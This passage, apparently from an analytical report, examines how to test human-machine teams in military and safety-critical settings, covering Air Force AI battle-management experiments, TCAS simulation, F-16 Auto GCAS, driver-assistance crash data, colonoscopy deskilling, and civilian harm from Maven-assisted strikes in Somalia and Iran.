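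DefenseScoop watched part of the event, and its report suggests that conditions were far from those of real service. Company staff often sat beside the battle managers during the 45-minute simulations, and some ran through the simulation themselves while airmen told them what to do. One battle manager, Captain Steven Mohan, said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. This setup is sensible when the aim is to improve software in a fortnight, but a crew in a war will not have a programmer there to help.

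### The 97% and the 48%

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and tools from seven development teams drew up courses of action, which are plans that set out a sequence of steps and the forces to carry them out. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes to make their plans, and 48% of those were valid.

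This compares a machine with unaided people, so it cannot tell a force how its battle managers would do with the tool.

The experiment was uneven even as a comparison of people with machines, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% appears to describe the people in general. Choosing the best tool after the test inflates its score, even if all the tools are equally good. If seven tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time and assessors checked 30 plans from each, the best would score about 89% on average through luck alone. Luck would matter much less with thousands of plans per tool, but the Air Force has not said how many plans the assessors checked or how the other tools scored, which a buyer who cannot be sure of getting the best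 tool needs to know.

Both the people and the machines received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's aims and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The winning company's staff had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. If that work takes a day, the tool can't produce a plan within a minute of new intelligence arriving. These staff are also part of the human-machine team, so a fair trial would count their hours and mistakes.

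The organisers deliberately made the task hard for the battle managers. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems included an unexplained electronic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The managers worked under time pressure with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

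The test is partly realistic, since people in war do have to solve unfamiliar problems quickly. But the 48% is a poor baseline for planning an ordinary airstrike, where the same people might do far better, or for a force that could spend the money on teaching its battle managers about ships and satellites. An airman at the July event told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment.

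The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Ohlund reported that his team had seen no hallucinations (outputs that an AI system invents), but said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Whose results did the Air Force publish?

The battle managers in the third experiment did work with the tools. One of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her "a solid starting point to build from". She was describing a team in which the machine makes a draft and the person finishes it. But the Air Force did not publish how many of the finished plans were valid. The clearest result for a human-machine team in any of the experiments is the decision time from April 2025.

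| Experiment | Reported result | Whose result it is |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decisions seven times faster | People using the software |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Three times as many valid solutions | The software |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Recommendations sixteen times faster and thirty times as many | The software |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 97% of plans valid, against 48% for people | The best tool |
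| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one | One officer's team, on his own estimate |
| DASH, July 2026 | No performance figures | |

A figure for people and the tool working as a team probably wouldn't have changed the comparison for the best tool. Even if battle managers caught none of its invalid plans, they would have to spoil about half of its valid ones before the team did as badly as people alone. A team figure could easily change the comparison for a weaker tool. If only 60% of its plans were valid and people caught none of the bad ones, spoiling one valid plan in five would bring the team down to 48%. Team figures therefore matter most for the weaker tools, whose own scores are also missing.

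It is also unclear what the assessors meant by "valid". A tactically sound plan can still put civilians at unnecessary risk. Battle managers are supposed to consider that risk when they choose a weapon, as DefenseScoop notes, but the published figures don't separate plans that would have failed from plans that would have harmed the wrong people. The accounts also don't make clear whether the assessors knew which plans came from a machine.

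### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other forces. Different companies wrote the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Airmen and members of the U.S. Space Force took part.

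A high validity figure for one tool can't replace a measurement of the finished plans, because errors accumulate when tools are chained. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, about 91% of the results contain no error. At 90% each, only about 73% do. Ohlund had told Breaking Defense that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, again independently, all 13 would be right in only about 67% of cases. People can catch errors between the steps, but only if they look at what passes from one tool to the next and have time to question it.

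The evidence from MASH is weaker than that from the earlier events. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could do five or six. The work without the tool again came first, with a week of practice in between, and the comparison comes from one team's recollection.

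The organisers also saw a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week. They credit the developers, who sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. The operators were learning at the same time, and nobody can separate the two effects without a group that kept using the first week's software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still going on and that he could describe only initial trends.

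*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, by Henley for the U.S. Air Force, describes another DASH in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions against targets and drew up courses of action. Measurement was more systematic this time, with software that assessed both the baseline runs and the runs with the companies' tools as they happened, and showed the results of each trial to the operators and developers. Scientists from the 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with military equipment, analysed the data. The organisers concluded that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's attention, but the article gives no figures for speed, errors or workload.

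Feedback after every run helps developers, but it makes the runs harder to use as a test, because both the tools and the people change from one run to the next. For a fair comparison, the Air Force could freeze the software at the end of the two weeks and run a crossover with crews who have not seen it. The baseline runs and the measuring software already exist, so much of the expense would be the extra crews.

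Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are closer to war than a puzzle with a known solution. But these may be harder to score, because assessors may disagree about which plan is better, and any bias for or against the machine could affect the result more.

### Thirteen soldiers and a mixed formation

In a study that the Army Research Laboratory published on September 30, 2026, soldiers operated a partly robotic formation, whereas the DASH tools advise people who then direct other people. Military Times reports that 13 soldiers took part in a two-week simulation in which they had one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a new type of aircraft from the Army's Future Vertical Lift programme, and drones that the ground and air crews shared. People controlled the opposing force, so it could adapt.

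The researchers found that the formation adapted quickly and developed effective ways to coordinate. The soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The researchers therefore consider such teamwork feasible under the conditions they tested.

The Military Times article mentions no baseline, such as the same soldiers fighting the same opponent with only crewed vehicles. It describes improvement over the formation's own earlier performance, but a formation can adapt rapidly and still fight worse than an ordinary one, as the infantry company did with IVAS. The article also gives no rate of wrongful engagements or missed targets.

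Workload may have stayed stable because the machines took over the extra work or because the soldiers became more skilled. The soldiers may also have stopped checking some of what the machines did, which would keep their workload down but let more errors through. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to insert known errors into the simulation and compare how many the soldiers caught in the first week and the second.

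If all 13 soldiers belonged to one formation, they are also only one example of how well such a formation fights. And simulated robots may be easier to work with than real ones. At Fort Carson in 2020, technical faults and slow autonomous driving were among the likely reasons soldiers drove the robotic vehicles by hand.

On October 2, 2026, the Army announced a new command to bring autonomous systems into its formations, and it wants to buy and field several kinds by fiscal 2028. Two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that brigades should train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases before the technology is perfect, so that they find failures early. If some brigades get the systems a year before others, the Army could choose the early brigades at random and compare how both groups do in the same exercises.

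The Army could make such a comparison sooner, in a programme for breaching minefields and other obstacles under fire. In July it chose four companies to build autonomous prototypes, and it plans to assess the unit that uses them in early 2027. Army engineers already breach minefields with crewed equipment, so a second unit could attempt the same obstacles with that equipment. Testers could then compare how long each unit took, how many soldiers it exposed to fire and how many mines it missed.

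## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a trial

A side-by-side test like the one suggested for the minefield units works only for errors that happen often enough to be counted in a trial. A crew's worst errors may be much rarer. Suppose that crews with the machine gun mistakenly attack one harmless vehicle in 1,000 and crews with the autonomous gun one in 2,000. The autonomous gun would halve mistaken attacks, but by the sample-size formula, testers would need about 47,000 independent trials per group to show it. At 100 vehicles a day, each group would need more than 15 months on the range.

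Even a trial with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. A crew that wrongly engages 1% of harmless vehicles still has about a 5% chance of making no such error in 300 encounters with them (0.99^300). So 300 error-free encounters rule out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence, but a rate of one in 200 remains quite possible. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence is 3 divided by the number of error-free encounters. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters if no errors occur, or about 4,700 if one does.

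Records from service have the same weakness. In GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety*, a 1996 review by Congress's auditors, statisticians from the American armed services said there were too few serious flying accidents to draw conclusions easily. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from the trade body for air traffic control services, warns that several years without an accident give limited insight into the risks controllers manage every day. Two aircraft that keep the required distance apart can still be in more danger than two that don't.

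Testers can estimate the rate of a rare accident with less testing by splitting it into more common events and measuring each one. Suppose that the autonomous gun marks one harmless vehicle in 1,000 as hostile and that its crew fails to stop one in ten of these false alarms. The crew then wrongly engages one harmless vehicle in 10,000. To see 30 such errors directly, testers would need 300,000 vehicles and a crew on duty throughout. But they could run the software on footage of 30,000 vehicles, which would produce about 30 false alarms, and show each false alarm to ten crews. In those 300 showings, the crews would miss about 30. Aviation engineers have used a more elaborate version of this method since the early 1980s.

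### Simulating collisions that hardly ever happen

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is an airliner's last defence against hitting another aircraft. Once a second it interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate where each is heading. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, it alerts the pilots so they can look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one climbs and the other descends. The pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, so a human-machine team provides the protection.

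Flight tests alone cannot measure this protection. According to Kuchar and Drumm's *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), jet airliners collide in the air about once every 100 million flight hours. Engineers therefore use flight tests to learn how the sensors, aircraft and pilots behave, then simulate the dangerous encounters.

The simulation needs an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of American radar recordings. The recordings covered 24 million flight hours and contained 393,077 encounters, or about one every 61 hours. They drew 500,000 encounters from the model, simulated each with and without TCAS, and counted the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft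 pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

Without TCAS, only about 3 encounters in 1,000 ended in a near-collision. At that rate, 500,000 ordinary encounters would produce about 1,500 near-collisions, and a system that eliminated 98% of them would leave about 30, too few for a precise estimate. The researchers therefore used importance sampling: they simulated dangerous encounters more often than they occur and gave each one less weight. An encounter simulated at ten times its natural frequency counts as a tenth of an encounter, much as testers would give less weight to each foggy trial if they ran extra ones at the checkpoint.

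The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. It counts both unresolved near-collisions, which happen with or without TCAS, and induced ones, which happen only with it, for example because an aircraft climbs into another that it would have missed. When both pilots follow their advisories promptly, the unresolved part is 1.28% and the induced part 0.31%, which gives a risk ratio of 1.59%.

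| Encounter, with TCAS version 7.1 | Risk ratio, American model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots follow their advisories promptly | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| One pilot ignores the advisory | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

(The European figures come from an earlier study, which included only one of the two software changes in version 7.1.)

TCAS has more trouble with aircraft that are climbing or descending, and these are more common in the European model. Espindle and colleagues give this as one reason for the higher European risk ratios, but it can't be the main one. For version 7.0 against aircraft without TCAS, the American risk ratio is 10.81% if the other aircraft is flying level and 16.10% if it isn't. Reweighting these figures to match the European share of level flight gives about 14%, well below the European ratio of 23.1%. The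 rest of the gap must come from other differences in the traffic or in how the researchers built the models.

Many accidents can also remain when the risk ratio is low. Without TCAS, the American model produces about seven times as many near-collisions per flight hour as the European one. If all pilots followed their advisories, TCAS would remove a larger share of the risk for American aircraft, but they would still have about six times as many near-collisions per flight hour as European ones.

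### Pilots who do not follow the advisory

On the night of July 1, 2002, a DHL cargo jet and a Russian Tu-154 airliner were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 35 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

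TCAS can reverse its instructions if an encounter is getting worse. A reversal would probably have saved both aircraft, since each crew would then have received an instruction it was willing to follow. Kuchar and Drumm explain that no reversal came because the unit on the Russian aircraft had priority, and it calculated that aircraft's path as if the pilots were climbing as instructed. On that path, the two aircraft would have missed each other. Even if the DHL unit had had priority, another rule would have blocked the reversal because the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically.

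European researchers proposed removing the 100-foot rule and having the software check whether the aircraft is moving as instructed. The simulations show why the risk ratio has to account for pilot response. If every pilot in the European model obeys, the old and new software have the same risk ratio, 2.0%, so a test with only obedient pilots would have missed the fault. If one pilot in each encounter ignores the advisory, the ratio is 23.1% with the old software and 20.2% with the new.

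Pilots often don't respond to TCAS advisories the way the software assumes. Lincoln Laboratory recorded 1,725 advisories around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006 and examined how pilots responded to instructions to climb. Only 13% of the responses met the software's assumption that pilots start within 5 seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. In 63%, the pilots moved in the right direction but more slowly or less sharply, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

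The size of any resulting error in the 1.59% risk ratio is unknown. Some of the pilots who moved the wrong way could probably see the other aircraft and knew it would miss them, and a slower climb is often enough. But the ratio describes pilots who were a small minority around Boston.

A delayed response can make TCAS harmful, because an advisory that was right when it appeared may be dangerous by the time the aircraft moves. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of the Global Hawk, a large American drone whose pilot sits on the ground. The risk ratio rises sharply once the response takes longer than 10 to 15 seconds, particularly at low altitude, and with long enough delays the drone would be safer without TCAS.

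The average response can be misleading too. Suppose that 90,000 of 100,000 encounters are easy and 10,000 are hard. Ignoring the advisory leads to a near-collision in one easy encounter in 1,000 and one hard encounter in 50, while following it always prevents one. If pilots ignore 20% of advisories in both kinds of encounter, there will be 58 near-collisions. If they ignore 15% in easy encounters and 65% in hard ones, they still ignore 20% overall, but there will be about 144. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, by Londner and Moss, warns that models which treat all encounters alike can underestimate risk. Its own model, built from radar recordings, makes the response depend on the encounter. A single catch rate for a gun's operators would have the same flaw if they were much more likely to miss false alarms in fog.

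### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Automatic ground-collision avoidance (Auto GCAS) works without any response from the pilot. It is meant to stop pilots from flying into the ground when they are disoriented or unconscious. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The U.S. Air Force had already put six warning systems on the F-16 with no change in the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot act on a warning, and other pilots found the early warnings so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

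In September 2014 the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its newer F-16s. The software compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. When the pilot has less than a second left to react, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. In tests, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the system rarely interferes with what they mean to do. They can also disable it.

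*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that developed Auto GCAS, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness in hard manoeuvres, came round while Auto GCAS was pulling up and helped to recover the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving both pilots. Auto GCAS waits until a conscious pilot would normally have acted, so these claims are easier to believe than they would be for a system that stepped in earlier.

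A rough check against older crashes supports the count. Before the system entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives in this way since 1979, about 2.5 aircraft a year. AFRL counted 10 aircraft saved by July 2020, about 1.7 a year. That rate is plausible if the system prevents most of these crashes in the aircraft that have it, although the fleet's size and flying hours also changed.

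Yearly losses from all causes are much harder to interpret. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists no F-16s destroyed in fiscal 2014, six in 2015, five in 2016, two each in 2017 and 2018, and one in 2019. Comparing 2014 with 2015 might suggest that Auto GCAS increased losses, while comparing 2015 with 2019 could suggest that it cut them by more than 80%. These totals include mid-air collisions and other accidents that Auto GCAS was not designed to prevent. Officials attributed the decline to new equipment "and/or procedures", without separating the effect of Auto GCAS from that of other changes.

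Comparing crashes before and after Auto GCAS was introduced would also be misleading, because some F-16s still flew without it. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in November and December 2014, after the Air Force had begun installing the system, and a pilot it had saved wrote that earlier installation might have prevented both. A better comparison would use crashes into the ground per flight hour in aircraft with and without Auto GCAS during the same years. Older F-16s did not get the system at first because they had analogue flight computers, but they would be an imperfect comparison group, since the Air National Guard and Reserve flew many of them and may have used them differently.

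Estimating an accident rate requires the number of flying hours as well as the number of crashes. Air Combat Command recounts that the Air Force halted an earlier version of the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that evidence and found that the study "did not have denominators", so he had to obtain them before he could use the data.

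A count of saves also leaves out both parts of the risk ratio, the accidents the system induces and those it fails to resolve. The developers recognised that an automatic pull-up could induce a mid-air collision. Unresolved accidents can occur when the pilot and the system lose their instruments at the same time. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 in South Korea that had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off and lost both Auto GCAS and the instrument that shows the pilot the horizon. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of crashes into terrain, but officials had given the same figure as a hope before it entered service.

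### Cars that steer while the driver watches

Partial driving automation reverses the roles that the pilot and the software have in the F-16. The car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, and the driver has to watch and take over when necessary. Early evidence looked good. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American organisation that analyses insurance losses, wrote that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes but called for more research (HLDI, 2019).

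Later studies did not confirm this. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, and that ProPILOT Assist brought no additional benefit. For BMWs and Minis, eDriving reports reductions of 13% with warnings and braking and 25% when the cars also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

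As Automotive Dive explains, the insurance data did not include the type of road, so they mixed motorway crashes with crashes on residential streets, where drivers would probably have had the system off. *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) therefore used police reports to compare crash rates per mile on the roads the systems were designed for. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer crashes there than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did have fewer crashes than those with simpler safety systems, but they also had fewer on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom use it. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference.

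Weapons testers could use this check. If the crews with the autonomous gun also made fewer errors than the other crews on nights when the gun was switched to manual, the testers should suspect that those crews were more skilled to begin with.

The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). That is a little too strong, because researchers can miss a benefit that exists. The cars studied were also from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. Still, these systems could steer and brake competently, yet they did not clearly reduce crashes.

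An autonomous gun with a soldier at the stop button divides the work much as these cars do. The equivalent of Auto GCAS would be a machine gun that soldiers aim and fire, with software that blocks the trigger at the last moment if it recognises a friendly or civilian vehicle. Because people would still choose every target, this gun could be the non-autonomous baseline. The evidence from F-16s and cars is too indirect to show that the soldier-aimed gun would do better than the autonomous one, but it is a good reason to include the soldier-aimed gun in a trial.

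### Building the same tools for a weapon

To calculate a risk ratio for the gun at the checkpoint, testers would have to simulate the same vehicles twice, once for each crew. They would therefore also need a model of the crew without the system, which uses the machine gun, the lamp and the radio. Suppose a million harmless vehicles pass. The machine-gun crew attacks 100 of them. The crew with the autonomous gun attacks 40 of those 100 and 20 others. The risk ratio is 0.6, of which 0.4 is unresolved and 0.2 is induced. The autonomous gun reduces the total by 40, but its crew also attacks 20 vehicles that the machine-gun crew would not have attacked, and a commander or a court may want to know which ones and why.

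The encounter model would start with civilian traffic. Cameras at existing checkpoints could record thousands of harmless approaches in different weather, including drivers who speed, miss the signs or stop too late. Often nobody will know who was inside a vehicle unless soldiers searched it. Testers could check the model by building it with data from some roads and seeing how well it predicts traffic on others. Espindle and colleagues made a similar check against 10,702 aircraft tracks from real encounters in which TCAS issued an advisory. Below 18,000 feet, between 60% and 70% of these aircraft were flying level, close to the share in their model.

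Running more simulations makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot add kinds of encounter that nobody recorded. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, on a newer collision-avoidance system, used simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The model that generated them was based on just over 12 million hours of radar data, so any dangerous situation missing from that data would also be missing from the simulations.

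The enemy is the hardest part to model. TCAS engineers can reasonably assume that encounters will look much the same whichever version is in use, but an enemy adapts to the weapon. It may even want the gun to kill civilians, for example by forcing a driver to race towards it. Testers should therefore calculate a separate ratio for each known trick. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 in ordinary traffic and 3 when the enemy uses some trick. The autonomous gun is then better only if encounters with the trick account for less than a fifth of the machine-gun crew's wrongful engagements. Testers would have to guess that share, but they would know how much the result depends on it.

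The opposing team from a live trial could check this part by identifying successful tricks that the model omits, as long as the team had no role in building the model.

The weapon itself is easier to simulate, up to a point. Kuchar and Drumm ran flight-certified TCAS software in their simulation, and testers could do the same with the gun's software. But TCAS uses a few numbers, such as range and altitude, while the gun's software needs pictures. Kuchar and Drumm note that lighting, haze, clouds and background clutter, which hardly mattered for TCAS, become critical for systems that use cameras. To check the simulated pictures, testers could film real vehicles, recreate the scenes in the simulator and run the software on both. If it marked 2% of the real vehicles as hostile but only 0.5% of the simulated ones, the simulator would be too easy.

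*Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) offers a pattern for modelling the operators. Its simulated drone pilots have a degree of awareness of the situation, make decisions, and respond after a delay and with varying strength. A model of the gun's operator would need the same elements and would have to let them vary with fatigue, fog and the number of recent false alarms. Testers could get the figures for this model by inserting known errors into exercises. They would have to keep the errors rare, because frequent errors would make the operators more alert than they are in service.

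A good operator model should predict the behaviour of crews who played no part in building it, including late in a long, quiet watch. In aviation, such predictions can be checked in service against recorded flight data. IATA, the airlines' trade association, and the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL have published guidance on using these data to assess whether pilots comply with TCAS. A gun could similarly record every alarm and how long the operator took to stop the gun, though the log would not show whether the operator was right.

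Finally, testers could check the whole simulation against events common enough to appear in a live trial. Before the trial, they would record their predictions of how many false alarms would occur and how many of these operators would stop with less than a second to spare. If they predicted 40 of these last-second stops and saw 90, nobody should trust their estimate of wrongful engagements. If they saw 42, the estimate would deserve more confidence, but it would still depend on how often operators fail to stop an engagement compared with how often they stop one at the last second, and the trial might not include any failures.

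## What changes after the system enters service

A trial measures how two crews perform on the test range. After the force buys the autonomous gun, soldiers practise less with the old one, commanders may order more attacks, engineers change the software, and the enemy learns how the new gun works. A comparison that was sound when the gun entered service can therefore be wrong two years later.

### Lost skill and the falling baseline

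The colonoscopy study is the only direct evidence Sánchez's review found that doctors lose skill after working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared the three months before the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps with the three months after. Once introduced, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

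| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Among examinations done after AI was introduced, AI appears to help by about 3 percentage points. But doctors using AI did about 3 points worse than the same doctors had done before they had it. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy got good results partly because the comparison group's skills had declined.

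The fall in unaided detection is statistically significant, but AI may not have caused it. The later patients were younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. The heavier workload is a harder problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 examinations in the second period against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could have happened without AI if their early results were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

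A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Their results are still compatible with a fall to about 23% in the last phase. The trial also left out smaller polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

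Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without it. The loss of skill may therefore fade once people work alone again. But a gun crew whose autonomous gun breaks down in the middle of an attack would have little time to recover its skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors who leave detection to software may put more effort into other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

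Suppose machine-gun crews wrongly engage 8 of every 1,000 harmless vehicles in the first trial, and crews with the autonomous gun wrongly engage 6. Two years later, the force repeats the trial with soldiers who have rarely used a machine gun since. They wrongly engage 14 with the machine gun and 9 with the autonomous gun. The difference in favor of the autonomous gun has grown from 2 to 5 per 1,000, although the crews make more errors with both weapons.

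The figure of 14 is the right baseline for predicting what would happen if the autonomous guns failed tomorrow. To judge whether buying them was a good decision, the force needs a baseline from crews who have kept practising with the machine gun. It will have such crews only if it keeps some units on that weapon from the start.

### More attacks

The expected number of wrongful engagements is the number of attacks multiplied by the error rate per attack. If a force makes 1,000 attacks and 4% are wrongful, it makes 40 wrongful engagements. If a new system halves the rate to 2% but the force makes 3,000 attacks, the expected number rises to 60. A trial that gives both crews the same traffic cannot reveal this increase, because the testers have fixed the number of opportunities to attack.

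More attacks may not be worse overall, since they might shorten a war or replace shelling that would have killed more civilians. Anyone who makes either argument should compare the harm from all the force's weapons over the whole campaign and show that the extra attacks achieved something.

In Somalia, the number of American strikes rose after the military introduced AI. Project Maven's software, which finds possible targets in drone footage, arrived there in December 2017. The journalist Shabibi (2026) used records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before the software arrived, and 153 alleged strikes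 and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

Civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. This calculation doesn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules that protected civilians and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

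Better detection can lead to more attacks. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi reports, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and two friends, both of whom died, were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the attack was an induced error in the sense used for TCAS, because it would probably not have happened without Maven.

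### The bombing of Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is roughly 400 targets a day after the first day. The share of wrong targets is unknown, but one in 1,000 would mean about 13 wrongful attacks in that month, and one in 100 would mean about 130.

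American planners used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said that Maven, with Anthropic's AI model Claude built in, had generated hundreds of possible targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them. The Pentagon did not immediately comment. Maven can change how much time people have to check each target, even though it is not an autonomous weapon.

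On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). That finding does not settle what part AI played in the attack.

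Most of what is known about the causes of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not released its investigation by late September. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts in the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst had noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system, so the main targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some staff at U.S. Central Command reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence of this kind. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Both articles relay the same Bloomberg report,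 so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), former military officials also blamed people rather than AI, because people had supplied the stale data. This is compatible with what the unnamed officials said, since some people may have left the wrong entry in the database and others may have failed to check it because they thought Maven would.

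We can't tell from this whether Maven raised or lowered the error rate per target. Without it, the military would probably have attacked fewer targets and checked each one for longer, so a fair comparison would have to include the difference in volume. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. If he is right, many of the additional attacks increased the risk to civilians without the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

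### When every gun makes the same mistake

Suppose a force has 100 autonomous guns, and on any night each has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it mark every bus as hostile. On average, one gun a night has the fault. If the faults are independent, usually none, one or two guns will have it, and the chance of ten or more having it on the same night is less than one in ten million. But if the fault is in software that all the guns share, and something they all encounter sets it off, all 100 guns fail together on one night in 100 and none fail on the other nights.

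The average error rate is the same in both cases, but only in the second could the force attack buses at every checkpoint in the country in one night. A 30-night trial would have a 74% chance of missing the shared fault, and testing more guns at once would not help, since they would all work or all fail together.

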